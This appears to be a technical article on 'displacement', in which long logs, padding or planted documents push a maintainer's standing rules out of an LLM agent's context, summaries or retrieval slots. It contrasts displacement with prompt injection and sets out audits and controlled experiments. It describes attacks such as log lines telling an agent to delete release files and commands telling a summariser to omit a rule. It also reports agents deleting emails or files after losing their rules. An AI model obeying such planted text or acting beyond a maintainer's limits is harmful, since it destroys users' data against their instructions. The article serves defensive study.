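# How Untrusted Content Displaces Trusted Instructions in Limited Context, Attention and Retrieval Budgets

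## What displacement is and how it differs from an injected instruction

Displacement is a failure in systems built on language models. It happens when other text takes the space needed for a rule the system should follow or evidence it should use. The other text need not be malicious. It can be a long build log, a chatty email thread or ten near-identical search results. In prompt injection, the better-known failure, somebody hides a command in a web page, an email or a log, and the model obeys it. Both failures can cause the same harm, such as a deleted file. But a filter that looks for hidden commands won't catch a long log that contains none, so anyone who designs or judges such a system needs to tell the two failures apart.

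### How an application builds the model's input

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both the input and the answer.

An application surrounds the model with ordinary software. Its developer writes a *system prompt*, which sets the model's job and its limits. The user adds *user messages*. When the model requests a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page, the software runs it and adds the result to the text as *tool output*. Many applications also search a store of documents and paste in the best matches as *retrieved documents*. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, with labels that mark who supplied each part.

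An agent is an application in which a model calls tools in a loop until it finishes a task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. After each tool call, Codex appends the output to the earlier text and sends all of it to the model again. The requests are stateless, meaning that the model keeps nothing between steps except what Codex sends back to it. One user message can trigger hundreds of tool calls, each adding to the text.

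The *context assembler* is the software that selects, cuts, summarises and orders the text for each step, and eventually it has to leave something out. It can drop whole messages or passages (*truncation*) or replace earlier history with a shorter summary (*compaction*). Codex compacts automatically once the text passes a set length. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ChatGPT truncates, keeping the newest and most relevant material first, and the user may not know which parts of the conversation remain.

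*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) expresses an action as a = M(E(H)), where the assembler E turns the raw history H into an input and the model M turns that input into the action a. A rule that a user typed at step one affects step two hundred only if E includes it in the input for that step.

Trusted and untrusted text therefore compete. A *budget* is any limited resource that they share, such as space in the context window. The *effective budget* is smaller than the advertised window size because it excludes fixed overhead, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions, and the space reserved for output. *Pressure*, written ρ, is the number of tokens of candidate data divided by the number of tokens available for data. When ρ is above 1, the assembler has to leave something out. Other budgets include the length limit on a summary, the output token limit on an answer, and the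 k *retrieval slots* in a search step that returns k documents or memories. Attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when the model produces the next one, is also a budget. The weights add up to one, so the *attention share* of a passage, the fraction of the weight that falls on it, can grow only if the share of the remaining text shrinks.

### Trust attaches to the source

A system that reads text from many sources needs a rule for whose instructions to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both base that rule on where the text comes from. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's, and gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) recognises three "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Documents, search results and tool results are not principals,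 and the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

*Trusted content* is text from a source with the authority to direct the system, or text that someone has vetted as evidence. *Untrusted content* is text from sources without that authority, such as web pages, emails, retrieved documents and tool outputs, and most of it is harmless.

"Trusted" and "untrusted" describe whether content has the authority to give instructions, not whether it is true. A build log from a well-kept test server is probably accurate, but it can't authorize a deletion. If a maintainer forbids a deletion for a mistaken reason, the ban still applies. Anthropic similarly allows Claude to rely on the output of a well-established programming tool and to doubt a low-quality website, but neither may give Claude orders.

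Designers disagree about where to draw the line between trusted and untrusted content. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) counts part of a web page as untrusted whenever the page's owner cannot vouch for it, even if the owner fetched it. *Trident* (2026), a security design for agents, treats every source as untrusted by default. An administrator can declare a whole source, such as the user's own calendar, trusted in advance if no attacker can write to it, but nothing changes the default while the agent runs. Under OpenAI's looser approach, a user who asks a coding agent to build a feature implicitly gives authority to the project's instruction files, even though these arrive as tool output.

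That looseness matters for displacement because a rule can have full authority and still come in through a channel that the assembler treats as disposable history. Santos-Grueiro advises recording authority by provenance, meaning where the text came from, and never inferring it from wording, so a document that claims to be system policy remains untrusted data.

### Two logs and one rule

Santos-Grueiro's main example is an agent that maintains a software repository. At the start, a maintainer tells it not to delete any release artifacts (the packaged files that users download) unless verification succeeds. This is a *standing rule*, a trusted instruction that should hold for all later steps. Santos-Grueiro calls it a policy, *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) calls it a governance constraint, and *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) uses "side constraint" for much the same thing. The agent then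 works through comments, test logs and its own planning notes. At the end, the maintainer asks it to finish the cleanup and report.

Suppose first that a stranger has planted a line in one of the logs telling the agent to delete the old release files, and the model obeys. The rule is still in the input, further up. The planted line is an *injected instruction*, a command hidden in untrusted content that the model obeys. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also requires that the agent makes a call its plan did not contain or that the injection corrupts a value the plan uses. Logs are a realistic route for such commands. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) lists a security advisory in which log headers from the error-monitoring service Sentry entered the model's context verbatim, so the model could mistake a crafted header for an instruction.

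In another version of this example, the log has no planted line or other command, only thousands of lines of compiler warnings. To make room, the assembler cuts the oldest history, including the maintainer's rule. The model receives the warnings, a list of files and a request to finish the cleanup, and it may well delete the release artifacts as clutter. As Santos-Grueiro writes, "No attacker has overridden the instruction hierarchy." This is an example of *displacement*, the loss of a trusted item's presence or influence because other content took its share of a budget. Chen contrasts injection, which adds a malicious instruction to the input, with displacement, which omits a legitimate one.

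Some standard ways of thinking about agent security also fail to cover the long log. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* ranks sources to resolve conflicts between instructions, which doesn't help when a rule never reached the input. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The planted command fails that requirement, but the deletion after the long log arguably meets it, since the maintainer did ask for a cleanup. The missing instruction was the one that limited the cleanup.

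A third kind of log, easy to confuse with the other two, falsely states that verification has succeeded. The model has the rule and applies it, but deletes the files because it relies on the false statement. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* uses the term "judgment manipulation" for untrusted text that sways a decision without giving an order. Neither keeping the rule in context nor removing commands from the log would stop it.

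### Absent, weakened, or present without effect

Displacement can leave a standing rule in one of three conditions. First, the rule may be absent from the final input, as above, which Santos-Grueiro calls eviction. This is the easiest condition to check for, because searching the input shows whether the rule is there.

The maintainer's rule may also survive in a weakened form. In Santos-Grueiro's example, compaction could turn it into "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". A search for the word "artifacts" would still find the rule but would not detect the change. A better test is whether the summary permits anything that the original forbade. A summary that is stricter than the original prevents some useful work, but it does not permit forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns more generally that overly aggressive compaction can lose subtle details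 whose importance appears only later. Santos-Grueiro adds a variant called misbinding, in which the words survive but attach to the wrong object, so that the ban now covers some other repository's files. In practice, misbinding belongs with the weakened rules, because the text looks right but no longer protects the original files.

In the remaining outcome, the rule is still in the input word for word, but the model's behaviour no longer reflects it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that most of the small models tested lost almost no accuracy when given neutral filler, but lost most of it when given statements that contradicted the relevant one. Anthropic's description of an "attention budget" that every new token depletes is therefore probably too simple. Liu's models were looking up facts, not following a rule, so for standing rules this outcome rests on thinner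 evidence than the other two. It is also the hardest to detect, because inspecting the input reveals nothing wrong.

Evidence can be displaced just as rules can. Suppose the repository agent still has its rule and searches for proof that verification succeeded. Ten near-identical notes about old builds fill the search's ten retrieval slots, and the vetted verification report, ranked eleventh, is left out. The agent knows the condition but cannot tell whether it holds. *Financial Evidence Crowding* (2026) documents a case of this kind in financial question answering, where supporting passages were among the retrieved candidates but ranked too low to reach the model. A better ordering of the same candidates brought many of these passages back.

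### Integrity, availability and exhaustion

Computer security distinguishes integrity, meaning that nobody has improperly altered the information, from availability, meaning that the information is there when someone needs it. An injected instruction attacks integrity. Santos-Grueiro classifies displacement as an availability problem when the rule is absent and an integrity problem when the rule is weakened. A rule that is present but has lost its influence fits neither category well. It is perhaps closest to a server that still responds but is too overloaded to be useful.

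The classification matters when someone checks what a defence covers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* offers guarantees against injection but expressly excludes availability attacks, which is reasonable for the problem it addresses. A buyer can therefore infer little from a guarantee against injected commands about whether the standing rules will still be in the input after a long session.

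Displacement resembles resource exhaustion in ordinary computing. A flood of valid requests fills a server's connection table and the next customer cannot connect, or a runaway log fills a disk and the database stops writing. No single request or log line need be malicious. But a full disk produces an error, whereas a prompt assembler that runs out of room may cut something and call the model anyway, and the answer will read as fluently as any other.

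AWS's *Context window overflow* instead compares displacement to a buffer overflow, in which input runs past the memory set aside for it and can let an attacker run code. The comparison suits AWS's example, where a user's text pushes the system prompt out of a twenty-token window and also tells the model to call everyone a potato. Because the example combines displacement and injection, it would be a poor one for learning about either. AWS also describes the window as a queue that always loses its oldest token first, which is not how Codex or ChatGPT manages a long conversation.

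Server operators respond to resource exhaustion by reserving capacity, limiting each client and turning away work that will not fit. Language model systems can use similar measures. *Pinning* exempts a standing rule from truncation and compaction and reinserts it word for word. A *quota* caps the share of a budget that one class of source may use, or reserves a minimum share for another. A *preflight check* verifies that every applicable standing rule is present and fits before the software calls the model.

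### What an attacker adds

Displacement doesn't require an attacker. Long tool outputs, planning notes and routine conversation can displace an early rule just as hostile padding can. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a mailbox agent worked for a simulated user who never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 continuations.

The attacker here is an outsider whose text the agent reads, such as someone who opens a pull request (a proposed code change), files a support ticket or sends an email. Santos-Grueiro assumes the attacker controls the length, placement, repetition, timing and framing of that text, but not the model, the assembler, the tools or the access rights.

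Long text can force the assembler to cut or summarise material. Placement matters too, because a long log that arrives between the rule and the cleanup request makes the rule old history just when the agent needs it. Repetition can fill retrieval slots with near-copies or bias a summary towards the attacker's material. The attacker mostly gains control over when displacement happens, and can disguise the attack as an ordinary nuisance. It is less clear that deliberate bulk does more damage. In Chen's experiments it led to violations in 26% of runs, against 30% for ordinary compaction, though some models did worse under the attack.

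Chen also tested an attack in which an outsider plants text telling the summariser to leave the rule out. This is an injected instruction that causes displacement. The model that deletes the files may never receive the planted command, only a summary without the rule.

An outsider who can only add padding may remove a restraint but cannot choose the action that follows, so the harm depends on what the remaining task leads the model to do. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 trials on five models with a fixed assembler. The rule was missing or damaged in 20 of them, but none of the 90 produced an unsafe proposal, possibly in part because the tool descriptions in every trial still hinted indirectly at the policy.

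## Finding the shared budgets and measuring how full they are

A long log can displace a rule only where both use the same limited resource. Assessing a system therefore requires a list of those resources and a measure of how close each is to running out. Most of this information is in the application's code, its request logs and the documentation of the products it uses.

### An audit in five steps

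The audit goes in this order:

1. Record the complete input for a step late in a long session, and list every limit that shaped it.
2. For each limit, list who can write into the budget, including strangers whose text arrives through a tool.
3. Find out who divides the budget up: the developer's code, a framework, the provider's server or the model.
4. Find out what goes first when the budget is full.
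5. Find out whether the user, the developer or the model learns that something has gone.

Recording the input can be difficult because the application's own records may differ from what the model receives. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results on Anthropic's servers, after the application has sent its request. Similarly, according to *Compaction* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's model-testing framework, Inspect, shortens only the model's input and keeps every message in the agent's history. An auditor who searches that history for a standing rule will find it even if the model never received it.

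Developers can also overlook some of the sources that fill a budget. In *Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes frequent context window overflow errors in an app whose users typed only short messages. The developer suspected the file search tool, or earlier history that OpenAI's servers were loading.

The table lists the budgets that an agent is likely to have. Individual products differ in the details.

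| Budget | Type | Who writes into it | Who allocates it | What goes first | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window tokens | Hard | Developer, user, model, tools, and strangers whose text the tools fetch | Context assembler or provider's server | Usually the oldest messages or tool results | Depends on the product: an error, a notice or nobody |
| Summary length | Hard | The summarising model, working from all the earlier text | Developer or provider, through the summary prompt and length limit | Whatever the summarising model leaves out | User may see that compaction happened, but not what it lost |
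| Attention | Soft | Every source in the input | The model | Nothing, but influence shrinks | Nobody |
| Retrieval slots | Hard | Anyone who can add to the searched store | Search software, through ranking and k | The lowest-ranked passages | Usually nobody |
| Memory slots | Hard | The agent, often drawing on text it has read | Framework | Notes beyond a length or number limit | Usually nobody |
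| Tool descriptions | Hard | Developer and operators of outside tool servers | Framework | Full descriptions, leaving only names | Developer, on inspecting the input |
| Reasoning tokens | Hard | The model | The model, within the output limit | Room for the answer, or reasoning from earlier turns | Application, through token counts |
| Output tokens | Hard | The model | Developer, through a maximum length | The end of the answer | Application, through a stop code |

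Software enforces the limit of a *hard* budget by removing content, refusing the request or stopping the answer. Attention is a *soft* budget. Everything stays in the input, but a passage may have less influence as other text is added. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot. An auditor can check a hard budget by counting, but has to run experiments on the model's behaviour to check a soft one.

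Tool descriptions, memories and retrieved passages have their own limits, and they also use up the context window. For example, Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes from earlier sessions, whichever comes first. It normally loads only the names of tools from outside servers and fetches a full description when a task needs one. An optional setting loads all the descriptions at the start if they fit within 10% of the window.

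Reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards an answer, are easy to leave out of the count. Anthropic counts them towards both the window and the output limit, so long reasoning can leave no room for the answer. Recent Claude models keep reasoning from earlier turns in the window by default, while older ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, drop it. Switching to a newer model can therefore fill the window faster, even if the application's code stays the same.

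### Calculating the space left for data

Santos-Grueiro gives a formula for the effective budget:

effective budget = window − fixed overhead − reserved output

Fixed overhead includes the current request as well as the system prompt and tool descriptions. The standing rules that apply to the task come out of the effective budget next, and what remains is the data budget. Pressure is then:

ρ = tokens of candidate data ÷ data budget

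Candidate data means everything the application would include if it had room, except the current request and the tool descriptions, which the formula has already subtracted.

In an invented example, an agent has a window of 128,000 tokens. Its system prompt and tool descriptions use 14,000, the current request uses 1,000, and the developer reserves 16,000 for the output. The standing rules take 3,000 tokens, and the agent has gathered 141,000 tokens of logs, files and conversation.

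- Effective budget: 128,000 − 15,000 − 16,000 = 97,000
- Data budget: 97,000 − 3,000 = 94,000
- Pressure: 141,000 ÷ 94,000 = 1.5

The assembler has to remove or condense 47,000 tokens. Comparing the data with the advertised window would suggest an excess of only 13,000. Overhead adds to the excess just as data does. If the developer connects another tool server whose descriptions take 20,000 tokens, the data budget falls to 74,000 and ρ rises to 1.9, although the agent has read nothing new. Overhead on that scale is plausible. Unblocked's *Claude Code Context Window*, a software vendor's blog post, estimates that the startup text and one tool server can fill a fifth of a 200,000-token window.

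If the developer instead moves the agent to a model with a million-token window, pressure falls to about 0.15 and all the data fits. But the rules now make up 1.9% of the input, down from 2.7% when the assembler cut the data to fit. We can't predict from these percentages whether the model will follow the rules, because token share is not the same as attention share, and Liu's results suggest that the content of the added text matters more than its length. Still, the example shows that a larger window can relieve a hard budget while adding to the load on the soft one.

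The calculation can be wrong because it uses the wrong window size. According to AWS, an application's window is often smaller than the model's because of service settings or limits the developer chose. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 has a million-token window through Anthropic's programming interface (API) but 500,000 tokens in the chat app, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. Frameworks also sometimes guess the window size. When Inspect cannot determine it, it prints a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens, which would be far too high for a small local model.

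Token counts can mislead too. Many providers offer caching to reduce the processing of repeated text. Cached text still occupies the window, but Anthropic reports it in separate fields, so an auditor who reads only the main input count will miss it. Counting words is also unreliable. In one of AWS's examples, an attacker replaces the spaces in an error message with underscores, which makes the text harder to split into tokens. A word counter would treat a whole line as one word. AWS therefore advises checking length after tokenization.

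ρ also does not cover limits measured in other units. One mode of AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, keeps a fixed number of recent messages regardless of their length, and Santos-Grueiro found that it dropped most early rules even at a ρ of 0.5. A stranger who can post many short comments could exhaust such a limit with very few tokens. An audit should record the pressure on each limit in that limit's own unit, such as messages, files, lines or search results.

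### Pressure in released agent runs

Santos-Grueiro also measured ρ in two sets of published agent records. In one, AutoGen agents handled 90 customer-service tasks from the tau2-bench/tau3 benchmark, which covers retail, airlines and telecoms. In the other, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, repaired software in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each snapshot captures the state just before a model call or an action.

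| Source | Snapshots | Median ρ | Maximum ρ | Share with ρ of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen/tau3 | 1,672 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0% |
| OpenHands/SWE-bench | 324 | 0.054 | 0.113 | 0% |

None of these runs came close to overflowing. Even the fullest OpenHands snapshot would have needed about nine times as much data, or a data budget one ninth the size, to reach a ρ of 1.

The result is reassuring about those benchmark tasks, but it doesn't establish how often deployed agents overflow. A benchmark task ends when the agent solves it or gives up, but a deployed agent may stay in one session for days. All 324 OpenHands snapshots come from just five conversations. The measurement also relied partly on counting pieces of text between spaces, which tends to undercount code and logs. The undercount alone probably wouldn't hide a ninefold difference, but longer sessions could easily produce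 one.

Measured fullness also depends on which limit is used. Santos-Grueiro divided by the budget recorded for each run, but many products start removing text well before the window is full. For those products, the useful denominator is the amount of data that fits before removal starts.

This evidence includes no comparable figures for deployed agents, so operators have to measure their own. They can log ρ at every model call and check the highest values as well as the average, because an agent that loses its rule for even one call can delete the wrong files. Some products already provide part of this. Claude Code's `/context` command breaks down current usage by category, and OpenClaw, an agent framework, records an estimate of pressure before each prompt, which users can see with `/status`.

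### When products start to remove text

Anthropic's API offers compaction, which automatically replaces the conversation history with a summary once the input reaches a set size. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* listed a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. The default is only 15% of a million-token window, so an auditor who calculated ρ from the full window would think there was plenty of room left when the server summarized the history. A separate feature, described in Anthropic's *Context editing*, clears old tool results once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. Both features apply only if the developer turns them on.

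Other products compact later. Inspect's compaction strategies act at 90% of the window by default. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives the same default for the company's agent software. OpenClaw can compact when usage exceeds the window minus a reserve. Claude Code compacts as it approaches the limit, and the exact point depends on the model and configuration. Unblocked puts it at roughly 967,000 tokens for million-token models, but users can set it lower.

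Some providers leave the timing to the developer. OpenAI compacts on its server when the input crosses a threshold the developer sets, which is 200,000 tokens in its sample code. xAI, which makes the Grok models, compacts only when the application requests it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends compaction on demand wherever it is available. The developer can then compact between tasks and keep recent turns word for word, but must write the code that determines when to compact.

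### What stays after a cut

Whether text survives compaction usually depends on where it sits, regardless of its authority. After automatic compaction, Anthropic's API drops every message before the summary. A rule in the system prompt stays because the application sends that prompt separately with each request. A rule the user typed survives only if the summary includes it or the developer's code adds it back. The default summary prompt calls for anything that would be helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention prohibitions or conditions on later actions. Developers can supply their own prompt, but it replaces the default completely, so a prompt containing only an instruction to preserve code snippets would remove even the general request for helpful information.

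When Claude Code compacts a conversation, what happens to an instruction depends on how it was loaded. The system prompt is unaffected, and Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, from disk. It also restores *skills*, which are sets of instructions for particular kinds of task, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total. If the skills exceed the total, it drops the least recently used ones. If one skill is too long, it keeps only the beginning, so a safety condition near the end of a long skill may disappear.

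Rules tied to folders are easier to lose. Claude Code loads such a rule when it opens a matching file, and compaction later summarises the rule with the rest of the conversation. The full text returns only when the agent opens another matching file. An agent that deletes the folder with one command might never open one. If a rule must persist, Anthropic advises moving it to the main instruction file or removing its folder restriction.

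Anthropic's version of tool-result clearing removes the oldest results first and keeps the three most recent tool uses by default. It keeps user messages, so clearing doesn't remove rules the user typed, and most of what it removes is untrusted content. But project instruction files and vetted evidence can also arrive as tool results. In the repository example, the agent could lose the report proving that verification succeeded while keeping three newer but irrelevant logs. Developers can exempt named tools from clearing, which helps if trusted material comes through a separate tool.

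Two of Inspect's methods, summarising and trimming, keep all system messages and the original input. Trimming also keeps 80% of the remaining conversation messages by default, discarding the oldest first. Neither method gives the same protection to a rule that a user adds halfway through the conversation.

An auditor cannot check the result of OpenAI's compaction by reading it, because the server returns an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer can confirm that compaction took place, but can't search the item for a rule. Tools that a developer adds during a conversation remain available after automatic compaction, but the developer has to supply them again after explicitly requesting compaction.

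### Errors and silent cuts

An overfull window does not always produce an error. Anthropic's API rejects a request if the input alone is longer than the window. If the input fits but the input plus the maximum output does not, Claude 4.5 and newer models accept the request. If the output then reaches the end of the window, it stops with the code `model_context_window_exceeded`. The rules are still in the input, but the output is cut short. An application that ignores the code could treat a truncated plan as complete.

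An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that older models silently truncated text, and that validation errors replaced this behaviour starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Chat apps can still drop the oldest text first as new text arrives, which makes them closer than the API to the queue AWS describes.

OpenAI lets developers choose what happens when the input is too long. According to RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Models::Responses::Response::Truncation*, which documents OpenAI's Ruby library, the default setting, `disabled`, returns an error. The alternative, `auto`, drops items from the beginning of the conversation, where a user's first instructions usually are, until the rest fits. In OpenAI's earlier description, quoted in the 2025 forum post *Documentation issues*, `auto` removed items from the middle. An audit therefore needs a date and should be repeated when a provider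 changes its service.

Compaction cannot always prevent an error. A conversation sent to OpenAI's separate compaction service must still fit in the model's window, and xAI's *Advanced API Usage* states that the company's version "cannot rescue a request that is already over the limit". One huge tool result can push an agent from a safe level past the window's limit. Docker's software tries to recover automatically after such an overflow.

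Recovery code deserves as much attention as the limit that triggers it. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, raises a specific error when the messages, system prompt and tool descriptions together exceed the context window. A developer can handle the error by stopping the task, or by deleting the oldest messages and retrying. With the second option, the user may never learn that the limit was exceeded, even though the provider reported it properly.

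Users often get little information. For example, Claude Code displays "Conversation compacted" without showing the summary. The model may get even less information about its remaining space. Anthropic's API gives a running count of remaining tokens only to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and no newer model receives it automatically.

A service may also behave differently from its documentation. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer reports that OpenAI's `auto` setting cut inputs of more than about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, on several models with much larger windows. This is one unconfirmed report, but testing for truncation is easy. AWS recommends sending prompts of increasing length, some that should fit and some that should not. Comparing the number of tokens sent with the number of input tokens the provider reports can reveal a cut even when the answer looks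 normal.

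## How to test whether displacement or an instruction caused a failure

An audit shows where a system could lose a standing rule, but finding out whether that loss caused a particular failure takes an experiment. Suppose the repository agent reads a long log and then deletes the release artifacts. The log may have displaced the maintainer's rule, the agent may have obeyed a command hidden in the log, or it might have deleted the files anyway. An investigator can separate these explanations by rerunning the task with one thing changed at a time and comparing how often the agent breaks the rule.

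A single rerun proves little, because a model's output varies from run to run. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) used same-snapshot replay, which restores the test environment to its state at the moment of compaction. Chu then ran the agent four times on each version of the summary, with the same random seeds for every version. A consistent difference in behaviour then points to the changed text as the cause.

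### Why attack success is not enough

Security tests usually report an *attack success rate*, the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable things and the judge measures them accurately.

Chen's compaction experiments show that the violation rate alone is weak evidence of what caused the violations. When a planted command told the summariser to leave out the rule, 28% of runs had violations. The rate was about the same with bulky text that contained no command, and with ordinary compaction and no attacker.

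Three separate scores are more informative than one combined score. *Rule presence* measures whether the final input contains the rule with its full meaning. *Rule-following* measures whether the agent's actions obey it. *Useful work* measures whether the agent completes the permitted part of the task.

An agent can break a rule that is still in its context, or do no harm after losing it. In the mailbox experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction*, the rule was missing in 75 of the 100 continuations, but the agent deleted emails in only 28 of those. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 continuations where the rule remained. Counting only deletions would miss the 47 continuations that had lost the rule but happened to do no harm. The figures are rough because the 100 continuations came from only 20 summaries.

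Useful work needs its own score because an agent that refuses everything never breaks a rule. Chen therefore also tested permitted versions of the forbidden actions, such as emailing a colleague when the rule banned only email to outsiders.

### Baselines and filler

The *no-rule baseline* leaves the rule out from the start to test whether the agent would have done the same thing without it. If the agent almost never violates the rule in this baseline, the task is a poor test of displacement, because losing the rule can hardly change anything. Chen found that compaction had no effect on a task that asked for a customer's social security number, which models tend to refuse to disclose whatever the local policy is.

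DeepSeek-V4, one of the models Chen tested, broke rules in 59% of runs after its history was compacted, compared with 37% in the baseline, where it never received the rules. The difference is only six runs out of 27, so it could be due to chance. Chen suggests that the summary made the pending task look normal. Summarising a history that never contained the rules would test this explanation.

The *full-context control* keeps the whole history, including the rule. It excludes the possibility that the model ignores or misunderstands the rule even when it can see it. The models Chen tested never broke a rule under this condition. But *Lost in Context Compaction* had a model choose between a compliant and a non-compliant answer, and it complied only 59% to 71% of the time with the rule somewhere in an uncompacted history of about 100,000 tokens. Without the rule, it complied 46% to 51% of the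 time, which is roughly chance. The rule had therefore lost much of its influence before any compaction.

*Lost in Context Compaction* combines such baselines into a measure called effective retention:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the rule) ÷ (compliance with the rule added back − compliance without the rule)

For one summariser, compliance was 58.5% after compaction, 46.1% without the rule and 98.3% with the rule added back. The summary therefore kept 12.4 of the 52.2 percentage points that the rule added. This is an effective retention of about 24%, so the raw 58.5% makes the summary look much better than it was.

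*Equal-length filler* replaces the suspect text with harmless text of the same length to test whether any text that long would have had the same effect. If the assembler cuts the rule either way, the log's length is enough to explain the failure. If only the original log causes violations, something in its content matters.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) used this control while keeping the rules in the input. The models worked through a scripted debugging session under formatting rules such as "never use bullet points". Some runs had only three ordinary tools, while others also had descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. For two models, Gamage also tested descriptions of 20 monitoring tools as filler. The filler accounted for 38% of the failures added by the cloud-tool descriptions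 in one model and none in the other. The rest were due to the content of the cloud-tool descriptions. The filler descriptions were longer, averaging 620 tokens each against 482, so their weaker effect can't be explained by their length being too short.

### Editing the summary and swapping the models

The most direct way to test whether losing a rule caused a failure is to remove or restore the rule by hand in a single summary and leave the rest unchanged. This excludes other damage from compaction, such as lost task details. In Chen's test, the model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back.

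A rule restored after the summary, next to the user's request, is easier to notice than one in its original place, so an improvement could come partly from the rule's prominence. A model can still disobey a prominent rule. In the mailbox experiment, restating the rule in the next user message reduced continuations with deletions from 30 to 13.

Chu refined the test by replacing the deleted sentence with neutral filler of similar length, so the summary did not shrink, and by adding a *control edit* that changed a different sentence. If the control edit alters behaviour just as much, the cause may be the disturbance to the summary rather than the content of the sentence under test.

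Chu's experiments also point to a cause besides displacement and injected instructions: a summariser can invent a permission, for example by treating a withdrawn approval as still valid. In an analysis Chu planned after seeing results, neutralising such false approvals cut the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. An investigator should therefore check a summary for permissions that nobody gave as well as for missing rules.

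These edits require a summary that people can read. With OpenAI's encrypted compaction, a developer can add the rule after the summary but can't remove or replace a sentence inside it.

A *model swap*, in which two models act on each other's summaries, tests whether the fault lies in writing the summary or in acting on it. Chen found that GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure, not the acting model. The same data suggest that both matter, because DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of runs when DeepSeek acted on them but 33% when Claude did. With 15 runs per pairing, the exact figures are uncertain.

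### One extra retrieval slot

A document that enters search results can push out a passage that the answer needed, or it can mislead the model about the passages that remain. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of relevant passages *information starvation* and the misleading influence *context contamination*.

Their attack plants a document that leads the model to give a fluent but useless answer. The system normally retrieved five passages, but they allowed six during attacks so that the planted document wouldn't push any out. Any harm therefore came from contamination rather than displacement. They also left out questions that the system already answered badly, so existing failures didn't count as successes for the attacker.

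The extra slot removes starvation from the test but doesn't measure it. For that, an investigator could compare these conditions:

| Added document | Five slots, one useful passage pushed out | Six slots, nothing pushed out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and irrelevant | Starvation only | Neither |
| Planted by an attacker | Starvation and contamination | Contamination only |

If the attacker adds three documents, the control needs three extra slots. A deployed system usually has a fixed number of slots, so its users would face the combined harm of displacement and the instruction.

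The missing passage must also have been a real candidate for retrieval. In *Financial Evidence Crowding*, the evidence for 147 questions didn't appear even in the top 100 results, so those failures came from poor search, not competition for the last few places. The study used controlled pools of documents to establish cause, and an ordinary index with no planted documents to see how often crowding arises by itself.

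### A two-by-two example

The simplest complete design for separating displacement from an injected instruction varies both. In this invented example, the repository agent reads one of two logs of equal length, either one with only neutral text or one that includes a command to delete the artifacts. The maintainer's rule is either pinned or left in the history, where the assembler can cut it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent breaks the rule.

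| Log | Rule pinned | Rule not pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 2% | 30% |
| Injected command | 20% | 45% |

The *displacement effect* is 30 − 2 = 28 percentage points. This supports the conclusion that, with this log and this assembler, leaving the rule unpinned causes many violations even without a command. Pinning can also make a rule more prominent, so the investigator should check that the violations occur mainly in runs where the rule was missing or weakened.

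The *instruction effect* is 20 − 2 = 18 points. Here the model has the rule and breaks it more often because of the command. Pinning is not enough to prevent these violations, so the system needs a separate defence against injection.

The *interaction* measures whether the two causes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Adding both effects to the 2% baseline predicts a 48% failure rate, but the observed rate is 45%, so the interaction is −3 points. If the causes acted independently, the combined rate would be about 43%, because some runs would have failed for either reason and a run can fail only once. The negative interaction therefore doesn't show that one cause protects against the other.

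With 100 runs in each cell, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 16 points, so the estimate of −3 points rules out only a very large interaction. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,700 runs per cell. The main effects are clearer, with intervals of roughly 19 to 37 points for displacement and 10 to 26 points for the instruction.

Without the command, the violation rate would still be 30%. A tester who ran only the bottom-right cell would report an attack success rate of 45% and might wrongly attribute all of it to the command.

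### Commands addressed to the summariser

When an injected command tells the summariser to omit a rule, an investigator should separately record the injected instruction as the cause and displacement as the mechanism. Recording both is useful because the system can address the cause by blocking the command, the mechanism by protecting the rule, or both.

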